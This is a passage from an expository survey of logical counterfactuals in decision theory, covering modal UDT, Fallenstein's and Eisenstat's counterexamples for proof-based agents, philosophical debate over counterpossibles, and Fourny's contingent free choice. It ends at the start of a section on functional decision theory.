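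1. Since the problem is extensional, each action has one true payoff, whoever takes it. Let φ be the sentence that lists these payoffs. For options 1 and 2, φ is equivalent to "PA is consistent".
2. With φ as an axiom, the theory proves the correct payoff claim for every action. The agent will reach the claim about the best action unless it stops at an earlier one.
3. An earlier claim must promise at least as much, because the agent tries the highest payoffs first. The enlarged theory is sound, so if the agent acts on that claim, it gets what the claim promises. No action pays more than the best one, so in either case the agent gets the best payoff.

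Adding φ gives the agent the payoff of every action, which may seem like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* uses a weaker assumption. If modal UDT's own theory proves which action any given rival decision theory written in GL takes on a provably extensional problem, and what payoff the rival gets, then modal UDT does at least as well. It can then prove that the rival's action would bring it the same payoff, so it either takes that action or stops earlier at a claim with a payoff at least as high.

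A comment on that post explains that the extra axiom doesn't have to be specific to the problem. The sentence φ keeps the same truth value from some world on, so PA+n proves it if n is large enough. It is therefore enough to assume that PA, PA+1 and so on, up to some point, are consistent. Another comment says the result should also hold for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

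How large n must be depends on the problem. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even PA+100 may be unable to predict an agent that uses only PA. If we change the payoffs for options 1 and 2 so that they depend on whether PA+200 is consistent, the agent using PA takes option 2 at worlds 1 to 201 and option 1 at world 202. PA+100 rules out only worlds 0 to 99, so it cannot prove which option the agent takes.

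The same post describes an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which uses a stronger theory for each successive question, so later searches can rely on the consistency of the theories used in earlier ones. In some environments, though, this version still does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

### Problems that punish one particular agent

The optimality result lets one choose the theory after seeing the problem. No single theory works for every provably extensional problem, because for any agent one can construct an "evil" problem that the agent gets wrong.

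The evil problem computes what its target would do when facing that same problem. It then pays $1,000,000 to any agent that chooses differently and $1,000 to any agent that makes the same choice. The target therefore gets $1,000, while a program that always takes the other option gets $1,000,000. The problem is still provably extensional, because the target's choice is a fixed fact about the problem and any other agent's payoff depends only on which option it takes.

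The table shows what happens if the target is modal UDT using PA, and how modal UDT using PA+2 does on the same problem. Both agents try option 1 first.

| World | Target, using PA | Payoff | Other agent, using PA+2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Option 1 | $1,000 | Option 1 | $1,000 |
| 1 | Option 2 | $1,000 | Option 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | Option 1 | $1,000 | Option 1 | $1,000 |
| 3 and above | Option 1 | $1,000 | Option 2 | $1,000,000 |

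The target tries each option to get $1,000,000, gets $1,000 both times, and settles on option 1 at every world from world 2 on. PA+2 therefore proves that the target takes option 1, so the agent using PA+2 can prove that option 2 pays $1,000,000, and takes it. But another evil problem has the agent using PA+2 as its target, and on that problem the agent gets only $1,000.

One commenter argued that these problems don't show that the target is unwise. To do better, another agent has to know what the target decides, which may require thinking longer than the target. Given this information as an axiom, modal UDT would do just as well, but it would no longer be the agent the problem targets. The improved optimality result reflects this view, since it requires modal UDT to match only rivals whose choices and payoffs its theory can prove.

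*Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality result is about whether another agent would have done better than modal UDT, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. In the evil problem, replacing the target with a program that takes option 2 raises the payoff to $1,000,000. But if the target itself took option 2, the problem's check of what the target does would also give option 2, and the payoff would still be $1,000. In the table, too, the target gets $1,000 at every world, whichever option it takes there. PA therefore proves that each option pays the target $1,000 and does not prove that either pays $1,000,000.

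## Payoff claims that are provable but look wrong

The chicken rule and searching for the best payoff first each prevent spurious conditionals from misleading an agent with a provability oracle. Fallenstein found that this is not enough, because PA can prove exactly one payoff for an action, without refuting the action, even when nobody would expect the action to bring that payoff. The example comes from asking what the agent is in effect imagining when it evaluates an action it will not take.

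### Models of PA as possible worlds

A *model* of PA is a collection of objects, with an addition and a multiplication, in which all the axioms of PA are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form one model. Others contain the ordinary numbers plus *nonstandard* numbers larger than all of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model.

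The agent accepts "two-boxing pays $1,000" if PA proves it, which means that U() returns 1,000 in every model of PA where A() returns 2. Fallenstein therefore reads the agent as treating these models as its possible worlds. It evaluates an action by looking at all the models in which it takes that action. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the models "impossible possible worlds" because A() has only one output in the standard model of PA.

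A() can return something else in a nonstandard model because its choice depends on which sentences have proofs. In some models, a nonstandard number satisfies the definition of "encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although it encodes no actual proof. PA counts as inconsistent in such a model, so every sentence counts as provable. These models correspond to world 0 in the previous section's tables, and the higher-numbered worlds correspond to models with milder defects.

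The chicken rule ensures that the agent takes each action in at least one model. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with this rule one-boxes, and it takes both boxes only in models where PA "proves" that it doesn't. Such models are an odd basis for judging the consequences of two-boxing, but here two-boxing pays $1,000 in every model, because the world program's payoff doesn't depend on what PA proves.

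### An action taken only where it pays worst

Fallenstein's problem makes the payoff depend on exactly that. With dollar amounts added, action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays $0. If a1 and a2 stand for taking the two actions, then:

- the payoff is $10 ↔ a1 and ¬□¬a1
- the payoff is $5 ↔ a2
- the payoff is $0 ↔ a1 and □¬a1

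No agent ever gets the $0. PA is sound, so if it proves that an agent does not take action 1, the agent does not take it. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets $10, including a program that returns 1 without any reasoning.

Modal UDT takes action 2. The table shows its choices when it uses PA and tries action 1 first.

| World | First claim that holds at all lower worlds | Choice | Payoff |
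|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1 pays $10 | Action 1 | $0 |
| 1 | Action 2 pays $10 | Action 2 | $5 |
| 2 and above | Action 2 pays $5 | Action 2 | $5 |

At world 0 everything is provable, including "the agent does not take action 1", so action 1 pays $0. From then on, this payoff contradicts the claim that action 1 pays $10. The agent never takes action 1 again, so PA proves that action 1 pays $0.

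Reversing the order of the actions doesn't help. The agent then takes action 2 at world 0 and action 1 only at world 1. At world 1, PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, because it didn't at world 0, so the payoff is again $0.

The claim "action 1 pays $0" is not a spurious conditional, because PA does not refute action 1 and proves no other payoff for it. The agent has found one payoff for each action, as it should, but the payoff for action 1 is wrong by $10.

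An agent using the stronger theory PA+1 avoids this failure. It ignores world 0, so it still takes action 1 at world 1. It gets $10 there because PA doesn't prove that it won't take action 1, since it took that action at world 0. It takes action 1 at every later world too. But if the payoff depends on what PA+1 proves about the agent, instead of what PA proves, the agent using PA+1 also gets only $5.

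The optimality result from the previous section does not cover this problem. Each action has one true payoff, whoever takes it, but GL cannot prove this because it cannot prove that the $0 never occurs.

### Judging another program from outside

An agent deciding what to do considers what would happen if it acted differently. Someone else may ask the same question afterwards to judge whether the agent chose well. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the first kind of counterfactual first-person and the second third-person.

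*A different angle on UDT* looks for a procedure that takes any environment and any agent in it and identifies the best option available to that agent. The post's first candidate, GlobalUDT, runs the best-payoff-first search on whatever program it is given, even one that makes no decisions at all:

```
def A():
    return Low

def U():
    return {High: 3, Medium: 2, Low: 1}[A()]
```

PA refutes both High and Medium, so it proves every payoff claim about each. GlobalUDT recommends whichever of the two it tries first, which may be Medium.

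The method works for a proof-based agent reasoning about itself only because PA cannot prove too early what the agent will do. Someone who judges the agent with a stronger theory loses this protection. For example, set theory can prove that the agent in the previous section's first Newcomb table one-boxes, and therefore also that two-boxing would have paid it $1,001,000. A judge who uses set theory and checks the highest payoff first will conclude that the agent should have taken both boxes.

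*Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a more careful definition, under which an action leads to a payoff if PA proves the payoff claim and does not refute the action. There are three possible results:

- **One payoff.** PA proves a single payoff for the action without refuting it.
- **Not enough counterfactuals.** PA refutes the action, so there is no model in which the program takes it.
- **Ambiguous counterfactuals.** PA proves no payoff, because the action pays different amounts in different models.

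For the program that always outputs Low, the definition gives no answer about High or Medium, which is better than a wrong answer. It classifies the previous section's option, which paid $1,000,000 if PA was consistent and $1,000 otherwise, as ambiguous. In both cases, the judge can see that something is missing.

There is no such warning in Fallenstein's problem, where the definition assigns a payoff of $0 to action 1 and $5 to action 2. *Third-person counterfactuals* proves that modal UDT takes the best action by this definition whenever every action is assigned a payoff. Here modal UDT meets that standard by taking action 2, even though this means turning down $10.

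One suggestion in the comments was to move on to PA+1, PA+2 and so on whenever PA's answer is ambiguous. This would help with the option whose payoff depends on consistency, but not with Fallenstein's problem, because PA's wrong answer there is unambiguous.

### Whether a constant program has options

*A different angle on UDT* suggests that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals would support the intuitive judgement that the program above should have output High, just as a program that always takes both boxes should have taken one. But it expresses doubt that this judgement is meaningful without a better account of what an agent is and where it is located in its environment.

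In an example from the discussion under the post, the environment contains three small programs, h(), m() and l(), which always output High, Medium and Low, respectively. It builds a payoff table by assigning 3 to the output of h(), then 2 to the output of m(), then 1 to the output of l(), and looks up the output of A() in that table. A() and l() are the same program under different names, so supposing that "the program that always outputs Low" outputs High could mean three things.

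| Which program outputs High instead | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only A() | The table is unchanged and lists 3 for High | 3 |
| Only l() | The table has no entry for Low, which A() still outputs | None |
| Both | The 1 assigned last replaces the 3 listed for High | 1 |

According to the post, none of these answers is objectively correct. The same goes for two copies of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the right choice depends on whether we suppose that one copy could change its action without the other changing too.

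Translating the programs into provability logic removes even their names. The sentence "A() outputs Low" becomes "true" and "A() outputs High" becomes "false", so a world program might contain a formula like "true and (false or not true)". *Third-person counterfactuals* concludes that, in this form, there is no good answer to which of these constants refer to the agent.

This problem can also affect more complicated agents. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* imagines someone who learns that they are a robot with known source code. They choose X over Y, then simulate the code and find that it outputs X. Every material conditional about choosing Y is then trivially true, as it is for High and Medium. If having options means not yet having worked out one's choice, then whether Y was an option depends on who is asking and how much they have computed.

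### Proof length as a test

When PA proves every payoff for an action, one could still try to pick out the right one by how hard it is to prove. Scott Garrabrant made this idea into a conjecture at a workshop on decision theory:

If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

If φ → ¬ψ has no proof, its shortest proof counts as infinitely long. In the five-and-ten problem, let φ be "the agent takes the $10" and ψ be "the payoff is $10". φ → ψ can be proved in a few lines from the world program. Proving φ → ¬ψ requires refuting φ, which usually takes much longer because the proof has to reason about the agent's code. For the program that always outputs Low, refuting φ takes about as few steps as proving φ → ψ, so the conjecture doesn't decide between the two implications.

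Garrabrant deliberately left three parts of the conjecture informal. "Much shorter" might mean half as long. The proof system is unspecified. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" refers to an intuition that people seem to share, for instance that an empty box is a consequence of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even for someone who one-boxes. The conjecture also gives only a sufficient condition, so it may miss some legitimate consequences.

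Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture was obviously false until they tried to find a counterexample. After several failed attempts, they named it the "Trolljecture".

### An agent that seems to control arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, published in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10" else 2

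def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 would seem to pay 10. But PA proves that it pays 0. The proof assumes the opposite, that A() returns 1 and U() does not return 0, and reasons in PA:

1. U() would have returned 0 if PA were inconsistent, so PA is consistent.
2. A() returned 1, so its search succeeded and PA proves A()=1 → U()=10.
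3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that A() returns 1, and therefore that U() returns 10.
4. If PA proved A()=1 → U()=0 as well, it would prove that U() returns both 10 and 0. PA is consistent, so it does not prove this.
5. Since PA does not prove A()=1 → U()=0, one can add the negation of that sentence to PA without creating a contradiction. The negation is the assumption we started with.

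So PA with the assumption added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this enlarged theory is inconsistent. The assumption therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves A()=1 → U()=0.

The table method confirms this. At world 0 the agent takes action 1 and gets 0, and at every later world it takes action 2 and gets 5. PA does not prove that action 1 yields any payoff other than 0, because world 0 is a counterexample.

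The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. PA also proves that if A() returns 1, PA is inconsistent, so the conjecture implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

Eisenstat's example also works if A() checks only proofs of up to n symbols. This version answers the possible objection that comparing a finite proof with a nonexistent one is not a fair test of a conjecture about proof length. By running the search, PA can prove that A() does not take action 1, so it proves both that action 1 pays 0 and that it pays 10. The length of the proof for 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Any proof for 10 must be longer than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

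Another defence is that an agent reasoning in PA doesn't know that PA is consistent, so it isn't justified in expecting 10. But such an agent should then be unsure what action 1 pays. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* finds it surprising that a notion of counterfactual would give the less plausible answer with certainty.

*Troll Bridge* retells the example as a story about a troll who blows up a bridge if someone crosses it for a bad reason. One reader thought the agent's reasoning made sense. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the agent should not cross. The reply compared this to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. Otherwise, they might reject the move only because they would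 have to be insane to play it.

As a guide to action, the proof goes wrong at step 2. That step infers from the action that the search must have succeeded, even though the search causes the action. The inference is logically valid, but when people ask what an action would lead to, they usually hold its causes fixed and change only its effects.

Applying this idea to mathematics would require saying which facts come before the agent's action and which come after. Eisenstat is pessimistic about finding an objective order and, in the discussion under *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, calls it absurd that 417 × 596 = 248,532 should come either before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

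### Adding consistency to the premises

Eisenstat's example refutes the conjecture if the proofs must be in PA. It also shows that the payoff claims a proof-based agent relies on can be wrong as counterfactuals even when they are not spurious. It does not affect Newcomb's problem or the five-and-ten problem, where the short proofs derive the payoff from the action using the world program, without using any facts about why the agent acted.

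It also leaves open a version of the conjecture with a stronger theory. Garrabrant had not fixed the proof system because a sentence may have no proof in PA but a very short one in a stronger theory, and people's intuition may rely on that short proof. The claim that action 1 pays 10 is such a sentence, since it can be proved in a line or two if we assume that PA is consistent.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* takes up this version. It adds both "PA is consistent" and "A() returns 1" to the axioms. Together they lead to a contradiction, so every sentence has a proof, and the post compares how long the proofs are. If d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ, the value of φ is

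d(¬φ) / (d(φ) + d(¬φ)).

The value is close to 1 if φ is much easier to prove than its negation. In Eisenstat's example, the proof that U() returns 10 needs only the code of U(). The proof that it returns 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. With made-up proof lengths of 200 symbols for "U() returns 10" and 9,800 for its negation, the value is 9,800/10,000 = 0.98.

This value can be close to 0 or 1 only if the nearest contradiction is far away. That partly matches how mathematicians think. They can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but not about what would follow if a simple sum came out differently. But mathematicians also reasoned sensibly in early set theory before anyone noticed the short contradiction now called Russell's paradox.

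Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revised conjecture as well, and later said there was "nothing deep" about it because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. Slepnev's world program, which has a long calculation in one branch, is an example of how such statements can distort a comparison of proof lengths. Assuming that PA is consistent does not shorten the calculation.

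*Counterfactual Induction* (2019) nevertheless develops the idea further. It adapts logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements, to give definite answers about impossible worlds based on proof length. The resulting values are not ordinary probabilities. For instance, four mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a value of ½, while "one of the four occurs" has a value of 1. Definite answers are an improvement over having every claim come out true, but they can still look wrong, as the 0 in Eisenstat's example does.

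*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) questions whether counterfactuals must follow proofs. It considers a separate "if" that has to be right only about the action the agent actually takes. A proof of A()=1 → U()=0 would then not force the agent to expect 0 from action 1, so it could take the action and get 10. This requirement alone is so weak that it also permits two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The post therefore looks for further constraints that would make the "if" match what the agent learns to expect from its actions, without forcing it to agree with every proof. It does not yet have a worked-out theory of this kind.

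## What "if I had chosen otherwise" means when it is impossible

An agent that doesn't use proofs to settle what its rejected options would have paid needs another way to judge such claims. Philosophers usually start from the account that Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed, on which a counterfactual is true if its then-part holds in the nearest possible worlds where its if-part holds.

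If A() returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, there is no possible world where it returns 2. As the first section showed, every claim about what two-boxing would have paid therefore counts as true. Kocurek's survey of the debate, *Counterpossibles*, compares this to saying that all the zebras in an office without zebras are wearing pants. Lewis accepted the result: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

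*Vacuism* is the view that every counterpossible is true in this way. If it is right, an agent can't rank its actions by which payoff claims are true. A() one-boxes, so the only true payoff claim about one-boxing is that it pays $1,000,000, but every payoff claim about two-boxing is true, including that it pays a billion dollars. For a program that two-boxes, every payoff claim about one-boxing is true instead. Counting all counterpossibles as false doesn't help either, because then no payoff claim about the rejected option is true.

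### The case for vacuism

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends vacuism in a paper also called *Counterpossibles*. His argument starts from the principle that if one thing cannot be true without another, then if the first were true, the second would be too. For example, cats can't be purple without being coloured, so if cats were purple, they would be coloured. Something impossible cannot be true at all, so it cannot be true without the payoff being a billion. It follows that if it were true, the payoff would be a billion. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject the principle, at least for impossible suppositions.

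Williamson also points to proofs by contradiction. If p were the largest prime, then one more than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p would be prime, because no prime up to p would divide it. It would also not be prime, because it would be larger than p. Mathematicians use both counterfactuals to show that there is no largest prime, so both should be true.

The same reasoning applies to a program. If the code of A() returns 1 and we suppose that it returns 2, it follows that 1 equals 2. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes Wolfgang Schwarz's point that, in functional decision theory, if we suppose a different output of the agent's decision function and reason from it as in a proof by contradiction, then anything would happen.

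Some counterpossibles nevertheless seem plainly false. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. The philosopher Daniel Nolan considers the claim that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Most people say this claim is false.

Williamson explains this by a rule of thumb. Once people accept "if this were so, that would be so", they reject any claim with the same if-part and an incompatible then-part. The rule is reliable when the if-part is possible. When it is impossible, both claims may follow from it, and people accept whichever they reach first and reject the other. Williamson thinks believers in impossible worlds mistake reaching one claim sooner for a difference in how near the worlds are.

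The agent that took $5 instead of $10 followed a similar rule, and its mistake shows that relying on the first answer can lead to bad choices.

A vacuist can still choose sensibly, because a claim can be true even if the person choosing can't establish it. On Williamson's view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles couldn't have used it to shorten his proof of the theorem, because he had no way to establish it beforehand. An agent can likewise rely on the payoff claims it has proved and ignore the other true ones. Proof-based agents work this way, so they face the same difficulties about which proofs to trust even if vacuism is correct.

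### Impossible worlds, near and far

Nonvacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. *Remarks on counterpossibles* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2013) gives the example of a student who thinks he would have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem if it had been false. His adviser replies that this will remain untrue even if he finishes graduate school. But the theorem is necessarily true, so according to vacuism the student's claim is true. Together with the adviser's remark, this implies that he will never finish graduate school. To avoid that conclusion, a vacuist has to say that the adviser's harmless-sounding remark was mistaken.

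Computer science provides a less artificial example. No program can solve the halting problem, determining whether any given program eventually stops. But if one could, another program could determine which formulas of first-order logic are valid. Kocurek reports an argument by the philosopher Matthias Jenny that comparisons of difficulty between unsolvable problems consist of counterfactuals like this one. If all such counterfactuals were true, every problem would count as solvable given a solution to the halting problem, which is wrong. Critics may reply that the counterfactuals only help teach definitions that don't need them.

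Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People can imagine how internet encryption would fail if it were true. Soares and Fallenstein think this "if" would still make sense after a proof that P ≠ NP.

Nonvacuists usually keep Lewis's account and add impossible worlds, so that some counterpossibles can be false. One can think of an impossible world as a set of sentences that includes something impossible but not everything that follows from it. According to Nolan, a world like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much nearer to ours than a world where every sentence is true. The children don't care about geometry in the nearer world, so the claim that they would have cared is false.

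Williamson objects that careful thought undermines such judgements. Suppose someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that 11 would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. Someone with 0 right answers would therefore have 1 right answer. Brogaard and Salerno reply that this argument assumes everything provable from the supposition holds in the nearest impossible world. They can describe a world where 5 + 7 is 13 and the number of right answers is 0 but not 1. They consider it nearer than Williamson's because it conflicts with fewer of the background facts that matter in the conversation.

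This reply depends on which worlds count as near. Brogaard and Salerno show that one natural measure, the number of actual truths a world preserves, gives absurd results. In *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. If this logic is in fact incorrect, we can compare two impossible worlds where it is correct, one where contradictions still imply everything and one where they don't. The first preserves more actual truths, so it counts as nearer. It would follow that if paraconsistent logic were correct, contradictions would still imply everything, which is what that logic denies.

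Brogaard and Salerno propose their own measure, but Baras (2020) proves in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* that it too has a counterintuitive consequence.

Many nonvacuists require an impossible world to contain, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. In *On Counterpossibles*, Bjerring proves that if such a world is logically inconsistent, it must break a basic rule for "and" or "not". For instance, it may contain both "A and B" and "not A". The requirement therefore gives wrong answers about what would be true if some rival logic were correct, since that logic may keep those rules.

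Bjerring sketches an account in which each world obeys some logic. On this account, if we suppose that a certain logic is correct, the nearest worlds are those that obey it. One could instead allow any set of sentences to be a world, but then nothing about worlds would explain why a world that contains one sentence should also contain another.

Bjerring's objection applies to suppositions about logic, but "A() returns 2" contradicts only arithmetic. A set of sentences can include that sentence and still obey all the rules for "and" and "not". The difficulty for a chooser is deciding which facts about other programs should change along with A().

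### Keeping the predictor's copy in step

Suppose again that the predictor runs P(), which is written differently from A() but provably returns the same answer. A() returns 1, and we want to know what two-boxing would have paid. The table compares the actual world with two impossible ones.

| | Actual world | Copy unchanged | Copy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A() returns | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| P() returns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
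| P() and A() agree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Box B | Full | Full | Empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we count preserved truths, the world where the copy is unchanged is nearer, because it keeps P()'s output and the contents of box B, while the other world keeps only the agreement between the programs. Two-boxing would then have paid $1,001,000, so the agent should take both boxes. Counting favours worlds where the supposed change has few consequences, which is the same fault as in the example about paraconsistent logic.

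We could give the agreement between P() and A() more weight than the contents of box B. The copy would then two-box too, and two-boxing would have paid $1,000. But a causal decision theorist would give more weight to the contents of the box, which the predictor has already settled. We can't resolve this by appealing to the background facts that matter in the conversation, because the two sides disagree about which facts matter.

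Mathematics gives us no special reason to keep the agreement either. PA proves that P() and A() agree, but it also proves that each of them returns 1. If we suppose that A() returns 2 and require the world to obey ordinary logic, we can't keep both "P() and A() agree" and "P() returns 1", but we could drop either one. If we also required the world to satisfy the axioms of PA, every sentence would follow, since PA refutes "A() returns 2". The models of PA from the previous section avoid this only for agents whose unchosen actions PA doesn't refute.

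In their reply to Williamson, Brogaard and Salerno deny that one can always replace an expression inside a counterpossible with another of equal value, because such replacements helped turn 5 + 7 = 13 into 0 = 1. This creates a further obstacle, since one would get from "A() returns 2" to "P() returns 2" by replacing A() with P(). A nonvacuist therefore needs a rule that allows this replacement but blocks the harmful ones. Kocurek suggests allowing a replacement when the equality would still hold under the supposition. In Newcomb's problem, one must then first show that P() and A() would still agree if A() returned 2, which is what the two sides dispute.

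The problem remains even if the predictor runs A() itself. In an impossible world, the first call to A() can return 1 and the second can return 2. The idea of an impossible world doesn't rule this out, so we have to add the requirement that the same program returns the same output everywhere. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a deterministic program does something it doesn't do, and how this affects other programs. They are not sure that a satisfactory general answer exists.

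### Choices that could have gone differently

Perhaps evaluating a decision doesn't require counterpossibles. Even if "this program returns 1" is a mathematical truth, "this person takes one box" is contingent. The person could have had other desires, and a robot could have had another program installed, so there are ordinary possible worlds where either of them takes both boxes.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives an account of options that fits this view. A hiker at a junction can turn left or right because different beliefs and desires would lead to different decisions. Someone falling out of a helicopter has no such control over their direction. In this sense, an agent can have several options even if its choice is predictable. Schwarz notes that people who build artificial agents take for granted that an agent's actions are predictable from its design and inputs.

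Schwarz also argues that the description of an option should include only what the agent is sure of. Suppose someone finds a bush and can't tell whether its berries are blueberries or a poisonous lookalike. Describing the option as "eat a blueberry" would hide the risk. By the same standard, an agent that hasn't worked out what it will do shouldn't describe two-boxing as "do what my program provably doesn't do", because both choices are still open as far as it knows.

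However, an option can be impossible without the agent knowing it. Williamson points out that people can understand and use a counterpossible without realising that it is one. The agent's ignorance explains how it can reason about both options, but a vacuist will still say that every claim about what would happen if it chose the impossible one is true.

Some philosophers think that this ignorance changes what "if" means. In an example from Kocurek's survey, a detective has narrowed a crime down to Jones and Smith, then learns that Smith was abroad. The detective can explain having questioned both by saying "if it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith". This is true as a report of the earlier evidence but false as a claim about what would have happened, because Smith would still have been abroad. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles say something substantial only when people read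 them as reports of evidence. An agent could accept "if I take both boxes, box B is empty" on that reading, but a causal decision theorist will say that choosing requires a claim about what would happen.

Defenders of counterpossibles reply that the predictor's forecast depends on the mathematical fact of what A() returns. The computer that runs A() could malfunction and take both boxes, but the predictor would still have worked out correctly that A() returns 1, so box B would be full and the payoff would be $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that the agent should suppose a change in the output of its algorithm, not in what its hardware does. *Functional decision theory* makes this supposition for every instance of the algorithm at once because, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains, if the agent's algorithm had a different output, so would every other instance of it.

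People sometimes seem to reason this way without being told to. Kocurek recounts David Vander Laan's example of a student who writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim "If the program printed 'Contradiction!', PA would be consistent" seems false, even though a malfunctioning computer could print the word while PA remained consistent. People apparently assume that the computer works properly, so they consider an impossible world although a possible one is available.

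Another way to make the forecast match the supposed choice uses only possible worlds. If the agent had had different desires before the predictor examined it, the predictor would have examined a different program and forecast a different choice. Two-boxing would then have paid $1,000. Such counterfactuals are called *backtracking* because they change the past to fit the supposed choice. Schwarz suggests that an account of what an agent can do should probably exclude them.

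Even with backtracking, evaluating the conditional in possible worlds doesn't always give the same answer as supposing that the algorithm's output is different. Suppose two programmers who have never met happen to write the same program, and the two copies cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the first programmer had written a program that defects, the second would still have written one that cooperates, so the first program would have received 3. If the program they share had returned "defect", both copies would have defected and received 1 each. Someone who thinks the second calculation is right needs a counterpossible.

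### Predictions that are correct in every world

In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) builds the link between choice and forecast into the set of possible worlds. Both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem can agree that the forecast is correct in the actual world, but they disagree about whether it would still have been correct if the agent had chosen differently. Fourny traces this disagreement to two definitions of free choice.

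Under *independent free choice*, everything the agent can't causally influence would have been the same whatever it chose. Let A > Q mean "if A were true, Q would be true". For any fact Q that the choice can't influence and any option Aᵢ, Fourny writes

Q ↔ (Aᵢ > Q).

If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it would still have forecast one-boxing had the agent taken both boxes.

Under *contingent free choice*, the forecast is correct in every possible world, and the agent is free because it chooses otherwise in some possible world. Even for an agent that one-boxes, it is true that if it had two-boxed, the forecast would have been two-boxing. This is written A₂ > P₂, where A₂ stands for two-boxing and P₂ for a forecast of two-boxing.

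| Actual choice and payoff | Other choice, with the past fixed | Other choice, with a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One box, $1,000,000 | Two boxes, $1,001,000 | Two boxes, $1,000 |
| Two boxes, $1,000 | One box, $0 | One box, $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both rows if the past is fixed, while one-boxing is better by $999,000 in both rows if the forecast is correct. Fourny regards each choice as rational under its own assumption and concludes that there is no paradox.

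Lewis held that worlds are nearer the more of their history they share, which would favour a world with the same past and a wrong forecast. Fourny doesn't need a new measure of closeness, because worlds with wrong forecasts are left out, so the nearest world where the agent two-boxes has an empty box. This doesn't mean that the choice causes the forecast, since two effects of a common cause can also depend on each other in this way without either causing the other.

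The mathematical agreement between P() and A() is not enough to justify Fourny's assumption. In a possible world where the agent runs another program, a predictor that still runs P() may be wrong, so the predictor has to adapt to whichever program the agent runs. Fourny's semantics therefore suits a predictor that examines the agent, but it doesn't determine what would happen if A() itself had a different output.

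Holding the past fixed also raises a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the past and the laws together then settle what the agent does. A different choice would require either a different past or a broken law. Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that accepting either is widely thought to cause trouble for causal decision theory. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that one can avoid both. A broken law of nature is at least not mathematically impossible, so the causal theorist's supposition doesn't make every payoff claim provable.

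Fourny applies the same idea to games in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017). A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, holds the other players' choices fixed when one player considers choosing differently. Fourny's players instead predict each other correctly in every possible world. To find the solution, one repeatedly removes any outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee.

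In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, so we remove the two outcomes where one player gets 0. This leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating now guarantees 2, so we remove mutual defection, and both players cooperate.

This method uses only the order of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation gave the second player 2.5 instead of 2, the result would be the same. Such differences may make Slepnev's proof-based solution fail, but Fourny's players don't have to prove what the other will do, because Fourny assumes their predictions are correct. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the method leaves at most one outcome, and in some games it leaves none.

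The assumption is also too strong for many predictors. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time is wrong in some possible worlds, so we can't exclude every world where the prediction is wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which programmers who know how an artificial agent works can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. With a fallible predictor, we need to know whether the prediction would have changed with the choice or stayed the same and been wrong before we can calculate what another choice would have paid.

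## Intervening on the output of an algorithm

A *causal graph* can show what would change with a choice. It has a node for each quantity in a situation and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out rules for calculating with such graphs, and causal decision theorists can use these rules to evaluate actions. *Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and a graphical form of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe both apply the same rules to a different node.

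### From the act to the algorithm

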